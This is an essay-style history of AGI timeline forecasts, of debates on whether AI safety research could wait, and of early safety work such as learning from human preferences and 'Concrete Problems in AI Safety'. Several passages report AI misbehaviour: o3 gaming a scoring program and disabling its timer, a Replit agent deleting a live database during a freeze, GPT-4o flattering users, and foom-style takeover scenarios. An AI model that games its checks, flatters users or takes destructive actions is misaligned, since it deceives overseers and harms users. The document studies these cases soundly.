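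They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The law did not hold up, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate gave a date within five years of their expected death.

Even before looking at the data, they expected experts to do badly. Experts become good at a judgement when they make it repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody has had that kind of feedback about the arrival of AGI. They also distinguished work that needs effort from work that needs a new idea. Managers can estimate fairly well how long a big project will take, but nobody knows when someone will have an idea. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a conjecture like that, even though they know exactly what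 needs proving, and AI is harder to predict because nobody knows which ideas are missing.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that their data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Both men agreed that the finding was wrong. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) said he was embarrassed and pointed out that Katja Grace of AI Impacts had been able to catch the error because he and Armstrong had published their data.

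Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they actually did.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, but they are so small that a few people could change the percentages a lot. Researchers who work specifically on AGI are more likely to expect it soon. That could be because they know more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. The table can't show which explanation is right.

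The correction does not fix another weakness in the comparison with failed predictions. A prediction could count as failed only if its date had passed by 2012, so a 1970 forecast for 2070 could not be included. There were also no successful predictions to compare with the failed ones, since AI had not arrived.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up version of the data. Its editors removed duplicates, surveys entered as single predictions, and entries that were not about general AI. They also added missing predictions, for a total of 65. They found no relation between a forecaster's age and how far off the forecaster thought AI was, so the Maes-Garreau law again did not hold.

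People who made public statements gave dates for human-level AI about ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys, presumably because those with something exciting to say are more likely to say it in public. The difference seems to have been larger in the early years. All six public predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* contrasts them with Michie's 1972 survey, whose respondents were about ten times as numerous and noticeably more pessimistic. The field's reputation for wild early optimism therefore comes partly from an unrepresentative group of researchers who made public predictions.

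Some of the original study's findings still hold. Every group except "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, and the forecasts disagree by a century or more. AI Impacts notes that this disagreement proves many individual forecasts wrong but doesn't show that the whole spread of them is uninformative. In a later study of five famous predictions about AI, including Kurzweil's, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. An explicit model is useful even when it does badly, as Hanson's estimate did, because anyone can find the assumption that failed.

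Brooks had relied on the mistaken finding in his 2014 essay. The data included more than one of his own predictions, and because of the misread column, he had been counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

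## Whether a distant date justified leaving safety research for later

Even if AGI was most likely a century or two away in 2015, as the sceptics believed, whether safety research could wait depended on how long the research would take and how likely AGI was to arrive much sooner.

Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years, and let *L* be the number of years from starting safety research to having adequate methods ready. If research starts now, the chance that AGI arrives before the methods are ready is *F*(*L*). If it starts *s* years from now, the chance is *F*(*L* + *s*), so waiting raises it by *F*(*L* + *s*) − *F*(*L*).

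If the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant, the median arrival date is 200 years away, and safety research needs 20 years, then starting now leaves a 6.7% chance that AGI arrives before the research is finished. Waiting 20 years to start raises that chance to 12.9%. The increase of about 6 percentage points comes entirely from the possibility that AGI arrives between 20 and 40 years from now, because even research started now would not be ready for an earlier arrival.

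The six-point increase nearly doubles the chance of being unprepared. According to the 2014 World Economic Forum article, the most cited AI scientists in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave an average chance of 8% that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad. If 8% is right for an unprepared world, the delay adds about half a percentage point, or 1 in 200, to the chance of such a catastrophe.

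Other forecasts give very different costs for the same 20-year delay.

| Forecast | Chance of being unprepared, starting now | Chance of being unprepared, starting in 20 years | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance, median 45 years away | 27% | 46% | 19 points |
| Constant yearly chance, median 200 years away | 7% | 13% | 6 points |
| No chance at all for 100 years | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
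| 90% sure of no chance for 100 years, 10% on a median of 30 years | 4% | 6% | 2 points |

Someone nearly certain that AGI is at least a century away loses almost nothing by waiting 20 years to start safety research. The second and third forecasts could have the same median, so a late median is not enough to justify waiting. The sceptic also has to be confident that AGI won't come early.

Hanson saw this, and relied on his view that progress comes in many small steps. On that view, he told AI Impacts, AGI might take 10% more or less time than expected. If the expected wait is 200 years and the standard deviation is 10% of that, the chance of arrival within 40 years is less than one in a quadrillion. Nobody should be that sure about a technology, because the assumption of steady progress might be wrong. The last row of the table shows the result if a forecaster allows a one in ten chance that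 the assumption is wrong.

Even if AGI were guaranteed to be at least a century away, waiting would be justified only if safety research needed much less than a century. If the research needed 90 years, people could safely wait only ten. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a LessWrong post drafted in 2017 as a reply to Hanson, argues that the safest approaches depend on solving hard philosophical problems, which might take a century.

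The formula overstates the case against waiting in one respect. It assumes that people who decide to wait will do so for the whole delay, whereas sensible people would start as soon as they saw AGI coming. If they had an even chance of seeing it at least 20 years ahead, the harm from waiting in the main example would fall from six points to three. The argument therefore depends largely on how long the preparation takes and whether there will be a warning.

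### How long preparation takes

Russell's asteroid, due to hit the Earth in 2069, is an example of a danger with a known date but an unknown lead time. Real asteroids strengthen his point, because deflecting one takes a bigger push the longer engineers wait. If we ignore the details of orbital mechanics, changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 6,300 kilometres in 20 years, roughly the radius of the Earth. Engineers who waited until a year before the impact would have to change its speed by 20 times as much to move it the same distance.

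Nobody in 2015 knew as much about AGI as astronomers would know about an asteroid they had to deflect, but Russell thought one fault in AI research was already visible. Researchers followed what he called the "standard model", in which a machine pursues a fixed objective, although people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly. If he was right, researchers could start replacing the standard model before anyone knew how to build AGI, and doing so would be easier before the whole industry depended on it.

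In another of Russell's comparisons, recounted in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, the date is uncertain. Aliens email humanity to say that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, later pointed out that someone with a reason to wait for the aliens to get closer would have a schedule of what to do and when, and that without one they would just be procrastinating. Few of the sceptics had a schedule, although Etzioni's canaries were a start. Hanson suggested setting up a tracking system so that people would know when the time had come.

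Some of the strongest advocates of early safety research did not expect AGI soon. Muehlhauser, who headed MIRI when he wrote the World Economic Forum article, said that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They still wanted work to begin because they thought a good outcome would probably take "several decades of research and coordination effort", so the claim that AGI was far away did not answer their argument.

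Muehlhauser gave no evidence for "several decades", however, and probably had none to give, since nobody had made AGI safe before. Estimates of the lead time were therefore at least as speculative as estimates of the date. He admitted that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research, and that the world might cooperate once the danger was near, as it did to protect the ozone layer.

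Governments did act quickly on ozone. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol two years later. But the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, so when the hole appeared, scientists already had a good idea of the cause. A quick response to a late discovery can work well if a few people have spent the previous decade studying the problem.

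### Whether there would be a warning

The day after Rutherford dismissed atomic energy in 1933, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atom and releases more neutrons, which hit more atoms. Russell uses the story to argue that nobody can predict a breakthrough. The Human Journey's page about his book *Human Compatible* quotes his conclusion that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy".

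The story is good evidence that a leading expert can be wrong about what is possible, but weaker evidence that a technology can arrive without notice. Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and physicists only discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms could be split. Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor in December 1942, and the first atomic bombs exploded in 1945. The twelve years between Szilard's idea and the bomb would have been enough notice for a problem that needed ten years, but much too little for one that needed several decades.

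Most physicists did not use those years to prepare, partly because they could not tell how close they were. Szilard later recalled that in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if people might die of it, so the two men could have agreed on the probability and still disagreed about what to do.

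Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), is the best-known argument that no clear warning of AGI would come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it.

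Yudkowsky argued that people in a group can fail to react to smoke because nobody wants to look panicky, so each person watches the others, who all seem calm. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, but an alarm lets everyone leave without looking foolish. He expected signs of AGI to be like smoke, in that each one would be open to argument and researchers who took it seriously would always risk embarrassment.

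He also doubted that most experts would recognise the signs. Whether a technology is near depends on what the leading team knows, and everyone else knows less. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Researchers who find their current tools hard to use may also forget that the tools will improve.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns. Both seem to have been right, though programs mastered the puzzles soon after the two years were up. So the researchers could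 forecast two years ahead fairly well when pressed to be specific, but their hesitation suggests that they had not been thinking in such detail when they said AGI was far away.

Nine years later, Yudkowsky seems right that no single event would settle the matter. ChatGPT came closest, changing Bengio's mind and getting governments to pay attention, but Ng was still comparing fears of extinction to science fiction in September 2026. Yudkowsky was less right about what would follow. He warned, in a passage MIRI quoted, that people who did not act despite the uncertainty would wait "until it's too late to help much, in the best case", but many people started work in 2023 without waiting for everyone to agree.

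People who began safety research in 2023 may or may not have started in time. If the lead time is 20 years, they will be ready in 2043, after Hinton's latest range of 2029 to 2036. If it is five years, they will be ready in 2028, before that range begins.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson expected AI to be a large part of the world when it came, and thought it would deserve a large effort then. He never said that people should ignore AI risk, but he thought that most of the effort on almost any problem should wait until the problem has taken a definite form, and that anyone who wants to start earlier has to show why this case is an exception.

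He asked AI Impacts to imagine someone in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that this person could not have done anything useful, and that it would have been absurd to train a field of experts on nuclear war who would die nine centuries before it was possible. He thought people should build up a research field shortly before they need it.

Engineers sometimes prevent accidents that have never happened. Before a nuclear plant opens, they consider how a pipe might burst or a support might break, alone or in combination, and change the design. But they can only do this because they have a design. Hanson thought nobody could do the same for AGI while it was just an abstract description. He also expected AI to go wrong in small ways first, as cars do. Each car crash is a local event that kills few people, so engineers can study real crashes instead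 of imagining them.

This is a strong argument against much of what people might have tried in 2015, such as detailed safeguards for the systems of the time. The comparison with the year 1000 is less convincing. Someone living then would have been right to be practically certain that nuclear weapons were more than 40 years away. An AI researcher in 2015 had much less reason to be certain that AGI was that far off.

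Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, also separated society's interests from those of the people building AI. He pointed out that firms and governments are already more powerful than any individual, and in a sense smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. Owners who lose control of an AI system will lose money and may face lawsuits, he argued, so they have good reason to be careful. He saw no reason for outsiders to worry about this decades or centuries in advance.

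He accepted two exceptions. One is "foom", in which a small team's AI improves itself so fast that it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. Law and competition could not restrain such a system, so its safety would depend on its original design. The other is for people who want today's humans to keep control of all future generations, which he thought very difficult and not obviously worthwhile. He considered foom possible but much less likely than Yudkowsky did, and concluded that for now society would gain much less from this work than its supporters thought.

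*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* gives other reasons to start early. Property rights might not protect people from machines far more capable than they are. Safe systems may also cost more to design and run, so if the first human-level systems are unsafe, safe ones might never catch up. And a takeover that seems slow to fast-thinking machines could still be quick for people. One commenter asked what would happen if AI took years to push people aside, but solving the safety problem from scratch took even longer. If that work takes 20 years, a five-year transition is too fast, even though it is much slower than the sudden jump in AI capability known as "foom".

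Hanson's case also depends more on his own forecast than he suggested in 2017. If AGI were ten years away and the necessary safety research took ten years, the research would need to start now even if progress were perfectly smooth.

Whether safety research could wait depends heavily on the chance that human-level AI arrives early. In the discussion under the post, one participant quoted Paul Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20. Another called these numbers "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them. If safety research needs ten years of lead time, delaying it by ten years adds 20 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared under Christiano's estimate, compared with about three if the yearly chance is constant and the median is 200 years.

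Hanson also worried that if the public hears for decades that dangerous AI is about to arrive, it may not listen when the danger is real. Enthusiasts have been saying for fifty years that the time has come to colonise space, and people have learned to ignore them. This is a good reason to be careful about what one claims, but a weaker reason to put off research, because a few dozen researchers can work on a problem without telling the public that disaster is imminent. Hanson made much the same distinction when he said that he would be far less worried if there were 100 experts rather than 100,000 fans.

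By 2022 he thought the people he disagreed with had stopped answering him. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he complained that advocates of work on AI risk had far more resources than sceptics, and asked readers to help him see what he was missing.

### Saving money for later

Donors who wait can invest their money. At a real return of 3% a year, a fund grows to 1.8 times its original size in 20 years. If AGI has a constant chance of arriving each year and the median wait is 200 years, there is a 93% chance that it won't arrive within those 20 years, so the expected amount still available for research is about 1.7 times the original sum. If money were all that mattered, the sceptic would have a good case for saving it.

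One participant in the discussion took nearly that position, saying that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". Others objected that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. A commenter guessed that in software, output grows with time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, doubling a team from 100 to 200 raises its output by only 15%, while giving it twice as long doubles its output. The commenter added that if a problem needs one breakthrough that a small team could make, many independent teams can search for it at the same time, and then money spent late would help a lot.

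According to *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, people in the field complained more often of a shortage of talent than of money. Donors can save money for later, but researchers who spend years on other work can't save that time for safety research. If the danger becomes obvious, there will be plenty of money anyway, so the donors' savings will add little.

Money saved for later can also be lost. In 2022, Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* modelled how fast donors should spend and argued that they should probably be spending more already. It put the total funds of donors in the effective altruism movement at about $46 billion, after growth of roughly 37% a year since 2015. Much of that growth came from new donors rather than from returns on money already saved. The article named the FTX Foundation as one of the most important funders.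 FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022.

### Which work to do first

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took the danger from AI seriously, partly agreed with those who wanted to wait. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written for the Global Priorities Project, he argued that people have trouble seeing far ahead which work will be useful. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety might find that they chose the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

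But he thought some kinds of work were worth more when done early. The earlier a movement heading in the wrong direction is corrected, the less effort it wastes. Training is more useful at the start of a career than at the end. Recruiting can compound because new members recruit others, and he thought an early hour of it might produce a hundred hours of work later. He warned that a movement that grew too fast might change its values or collapse.

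Ord's last consideration was what he called serial depth. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until they have finished the ninth, and some research also has to be done in order, so adding people at the end can't make up for lost years. Ord was least sure of this consideration. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, which would hardly justify starting decades ahead.

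He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting, and leaving most of the direct research for later decades. He assumed, based on Müller and Bostrom's survey, that human-level AI was about 25 to 35 years away. So in 2014 he expected AGI within his lifetime, but gave much the same advice about direct research as people who thought it was centuries away. He allowed for some early research to find out whether the danger was credible and to win the respect of other academics. A reader added that people who only talk about doing research tend to attract others who like to talk about it.

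*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do more direct safety research early. If AGI arrives in ten years, only the people already working on safety will have been able to help, so each of them matters more than if it arrives in 50 years, when many others will have had time to contribute.

His argument depends on diminishing returns. He suggested that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done, so going from 10 years of work to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. An extra year of work would then help ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth as much work in total.

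He compared work aimed at AGI within 20 years with work aimed at AGI 20 to 70 years away, using estimates from colleagues at FHI. Their median estimates made the early case 0.22 times as likely as the later one. But they thought present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, which would also receive a tenth as much total effort. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so an extra year of work on the early case was worth about three times as much as a year on the later one.

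His second model counted only the future work that present efforts would attract. In that model, each problem's share of past effort matters, and the median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so preparing for the later case was about one and a half times as valuable as preparing for the early one. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and concluded only weakly that people should pay more attention to early arrival.

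The individual estimates varied so much that the first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest figure for every quantity and 153 with the highest. The models also compare only two ways of spending on safety, so they can't be used to work out how much to spend in total.

The argument also applies to a sceptic who assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI and a median arrival time of 200 years. On those assumptions, AGI is 0.45 times as likely to arrive in the next 20 years as in the 50 years after that, about twice the ratio that the FHI researchers gave. Such a sceptic should think both cases unlikely, but should put an even larger share of any safety effort into the earlier one.

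Cotton-Barratt also saw why few people would want to do this work. If AGI has a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years, it most likely won't, and afterwards the chance will look as if it had always been zero. It is hard to ask people to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time.

Ord, Cotton-Barratt and Hanson disagreed about AI, but their arguments fit together fairly well when applied to separate tasks.

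| Work | Best time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether the danger is real and which part matters most | Early | An early change of direction saves more effort |
| Training people | Early | They can use the skills for longer |
| Recruiting researchers and donors | Early | They bring in others, until interest levels off |
| Research in which each step depends on the one before | Early | Extra people can't do the steps all at once |
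| Methods for AGI that arrives within 20 years | Early | Nobody will have time to do this work later |
| Safeguards for a particular design | Late | Nobody knows the design yet |
| Checking a finished system for faults | Late | There is nothing to check until it exists |

### How much effort a distant danger deserved

Almost nobody in this dispute thought there should be no early work. Hanson said the right amount was "not zero at any time", because somebody always has to be asking whether the time has come, and only people who know the subject can answer. He thought 100 people were probably enough to think about the problem in the abstract, and that even ten might be. In the mid-2010s probably no more than about a hundred people worked full time on AGI safety, so by Hanson's standard the field that the sceptics were objecting to was about the right size.

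He objected more to how much attention the subject received. Few people think seriously about the distant future, and he believed that far too many of them were thinking about AI. He wanted them to divide their effort among possible futures roughly in proportion to how likely each one was, with some extra for the most extreme. Ng and Etzioni similarly complained that a politician worrying about a robot uprising has less time for present problems such as unemployment. That distraction is real, but it comes mostly from speeches and headlines, since a hundred researchers take very little away from anyone working on jobs.

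A rough calculation shows why a small early effort was easy to justify and a very large one was not. A hundred researchers at $200,000 a year would cost $400 million over 20 years. Given the 200-year median and the survey's 8%, a 20-year delay adds about half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that could kill 8 billion people, or 40 million deaths on average. If the early research had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing those deaths, it would save 40,000 lives on average, at $10,000 each. American regulators routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved.

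If 100,000 researchers had the same chance of success, each life saved would cost $10 million, and a reasonable person could object. Someone certain that human-level AI would not arrive for a century could object even to the first hundred researchers, if safety research needed only a short lead time. None of the best-known sceptics gave reasons for that much certainty, and Ng said he didn't know.

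The calculation depends most on the one chance in a thousand, which is a guess. Littman's airbag argument and Ng's remark about productive work both imply that the real chance was close to zero, whatever the date of AGI. If they were right, paying even a hundred researchers in 2015 was a waste of money.

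## What early safety research produced

Ng said in 2015 that he did not know how to work productively on the dangers of advanced AI. A few dozen people were already trying to, while most researchers thought AGI was decades away. Nearly every chatbot is now built using some of their work, though other parts of it have hardly been used.

### Who was working on it

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, which called AI safety a "nascent field". That July FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

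The average grant was about $190,000 over up to three years, which might support one doctoral student. AI Impacts won $49,310. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Many of the projects, such as a study of how people could keep control of AI-driven weapons, had little to do with AGI. Three teams worked on programs that learn what people want by watching them.

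Some of the winners expected human-level AI to take a long time. Francesca Rossi, who called the programme "much needed", told Hanson in the same year something that implied her own subfield would take another 180 years to reach human level.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put the combined budgets of groups explicitly trying to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence at about $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5. For comparison, about 8,500 people attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018, according to *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*.

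The growth in spending overstates the growth in research. Several people moved from non-profits to companies, where they cost much more to employ, so total spending rose without anyone new joining the field.

The field is much larger if safety is defined more broadly. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were about safety. That is over 8,000 papers, far more than the few dozen people worried about superintelligence could have written, so most must have come from researchers with other concerns.

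### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually does more of whatever raises the reward. Somebody has to write the formula that calculates the reward. This is easy for a video game with a score, but nobody knows how to write a good formula for a tidy table or a graceful backflip. A formula that is nearly right can be worse than useless, because the program will pursue whatever the formula rewards rather than what its writer intended.

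In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had the program learn the rule from people instead. One of their reasons was the worry about machines with the wrong objectives, for which they cited Bostrom and Russell. Three processes run at the same time. The program acts in its simulated world and tries to maximise its predicted reward. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the program's behaviour and says which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and its predictions become the program's reward.

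The reward model gives each clip a total score. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A clip that scores 1 point higher should be preferred 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher should be preferred 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 95% to 91% and keeps a few careless answers from distorting the scores.

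"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes training a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, making 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again. Nobody had shown it how, and it isn't clear how anyone could have written the reward by hand.

The method also did well on standard tasks with a known reward, which the experimenters hid from the program. With 700 comparisons from people, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In *Qbert* the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

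In some of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a computer replaced the human judges and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. When the computer gave all its feedback at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in *Pong* but not to score any, so the same rally went on forever. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the program was trained to maximise that part. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the program's behaviour changes.

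Researchers had trained programs on human ratings since at least 2009, and in 2012 two groups had published methods closely related to the one Christiano and colleagues used. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with large neural networks at a reasonable price. They estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour, at the American minimum wage.

### From backflips to chatbots

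Christiano had wanted from the beginning to apply the method to language. He tried it in 2017, but language models were too weak for the result to be worth pursuing. His team at OpenAI finished its first project with language models in 2019, and he later said his schedule had been too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

GPT-3 had been trained to continue text, not to do what a user asks. If someone told it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which cites the 2017 work, describes how OpenAI dealt with this. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train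 the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

InstructGPT had the same design as GPT-3 but followed instructions much more reliably. People preferred the answers of a small version to those of the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later in 2022.

About seven years passed between Christiano's first writing on the subject in 2015 and InstructGPT. The argument about waiting depends on how long such research takes, and this is one of the few real examples, though only for a partial method.

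In 2026, companies still use human preferences to shape how a model talks and what it refuses to do, although AI models now make many of the comparisons between answers. Much of the training for mathematics and programming rewards answers that pass a computer's check, so nobody has to compare them.

The method's main weakness is that it rewards whatever people approve of, which may not be good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said it had introduced a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

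People also can't reward good work if they can't recognise it. Anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip, but physicists are still arguing about the 83-page theory of quantum gravity written with Astra. Christiano expected this problem from the start. He thought simple versions of the method would run into trouble and might prove unworkable, and he wanted to build one partly so that people could study how it failed.

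### The five problems of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five ways a machine-learning system could cause an accident, and suggested experiments that researchers could already do on each. It illustrated all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Nearly all of these problems have since turned up in real systems, though some cases fit only loosely.

| Problem | The cleaning robot in 2016 | Later record |
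|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its vision so that it sees no mess | Language models cheat on programming tests |
| Oversight that is too expensive to give often | Can't ask the owner about every object it might throw away | GPT-4o learned to flatter users, whose quick ratings were a cheap substitute for careful judgement |
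| Unsafe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Rare in products, which do most of their trial and error before release |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Uses office methods on a factory floor | Waymo's cars blocked junctions when a power cut darkened the traffic lights in December 2025 |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original paper's problems to real cases and looked for what the list had left out. The 2024 paper criticized the list for sorting accidents by the stage of technical design at which something went wrong, because a real accident can also depend on who deployed the system and who was supposed to be watching it.

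Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 did this repeatedly. One task was to write a faster version of some code for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote a program that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated. It also disabled a function that the scorer needed to time the program. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user had wanted, it answered no all ten times.

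Amodei and colleagues had described almost exactly this. They pointed out that a reward always has to be computed somewhere, so a capable program could tamper with the computation, as a game-playing program might interfere with the sensor that counts its score. They expected reward hacking to become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex. The behaviour also depends heavily on opportunity. In METR's tests, o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring code, but in less than 1% of its attempts at a larger set.

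"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that cases of reward hacking, in which a system meets its stated goal in an unintended way, had common causes and deserved general solutions, though each was easy to dismiss as a designer's mistake. The problem was already known. One of the paper's examples was a circuit that an evolutionary program had designed to keep time, which was actually a radio picking up signals from a nearby computer.

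Amodei and colleagues also suggested about ten remedies, some of which developers now use. One was the trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved system would leave alone, so monitoring it can reveal cheating. Anthropic used much the same idea in 2025 when it tested its models on programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Such tests help developers measure the problem, but it still occurred nine years after the warning. Amodei and colleagues had said that a full solution seemed very difficult.

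### The theory of ideal agents

MIRI took a more abstract approach, which it called agent foundations. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical questions about ideal reasoners, such as how a program should reason about a world that contains the program itself, and how it should choose when another agent can predict its choice. MIRI hoped the answers would help people build an AGI whose behaviour they could understand from the start, whatever its design.

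Some of the mathematics was good. In 2016 MIRI's researchers published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. But the method is far too slow to use on any real problem, and companies train language models without it.

In 2017 MIRI started a second, mostly secret programme to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to make safe than neural networks. *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes MIRI's director, Nate Soares, as saying it had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the theory, the difficulty of the subject or MIRI's execution. MIRI continued its work on agent foundations and still had hopes for some of it. Soares's verdict did not cover that work, though people sometimes quote it as if it did.

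MIRI later made a broader judgement in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which said that "not much progress" had been made relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". The update put policy and public communication ahead of research. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that this change had eliminated the agent foundations team. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) was saying that progress had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

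MIRI gave up partly because it no longer expected to have enough time, so its decision doesn't clearly support the sceptics. In late 2023 its researchers' median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Slow work on foundations makes most sense if AGI is a century off, as the sceptics believed, because later generations can build on it. The sceptics' forecast was therefore a reason to fund this kind of research, provided that anyone could tell which mathematics would matter.

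MIRI would not accept preference learning as a success either. In its view, most of the field has not worked on the central problem of how to control a system smarter than its makers. A method that makes chatbots helpful may not help with that problem, and no one has been able to test it on a superintelligent machine because none exists yet.

### Whether the work helped

Preference learning also made AI more profitable. ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and some people who worry about AI think the research behind ChatGPT did more harm than good. One critic estimated that ChatGPT brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI and shortened the time until AGI by eight to sixteen weeks. Christiano thought the release had brought AGI one to four weeks closer, and guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought it only a few days closer.

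Even sixteen weeks is short compared with the years that safety research takes. But these estimates are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. They also leave out the effect of more companies competing, each with less reason to be careful. Amodei, who worked on both *Concrete Problems* and the backflip experiment, went on to head Anthropic, one of the main competitors.

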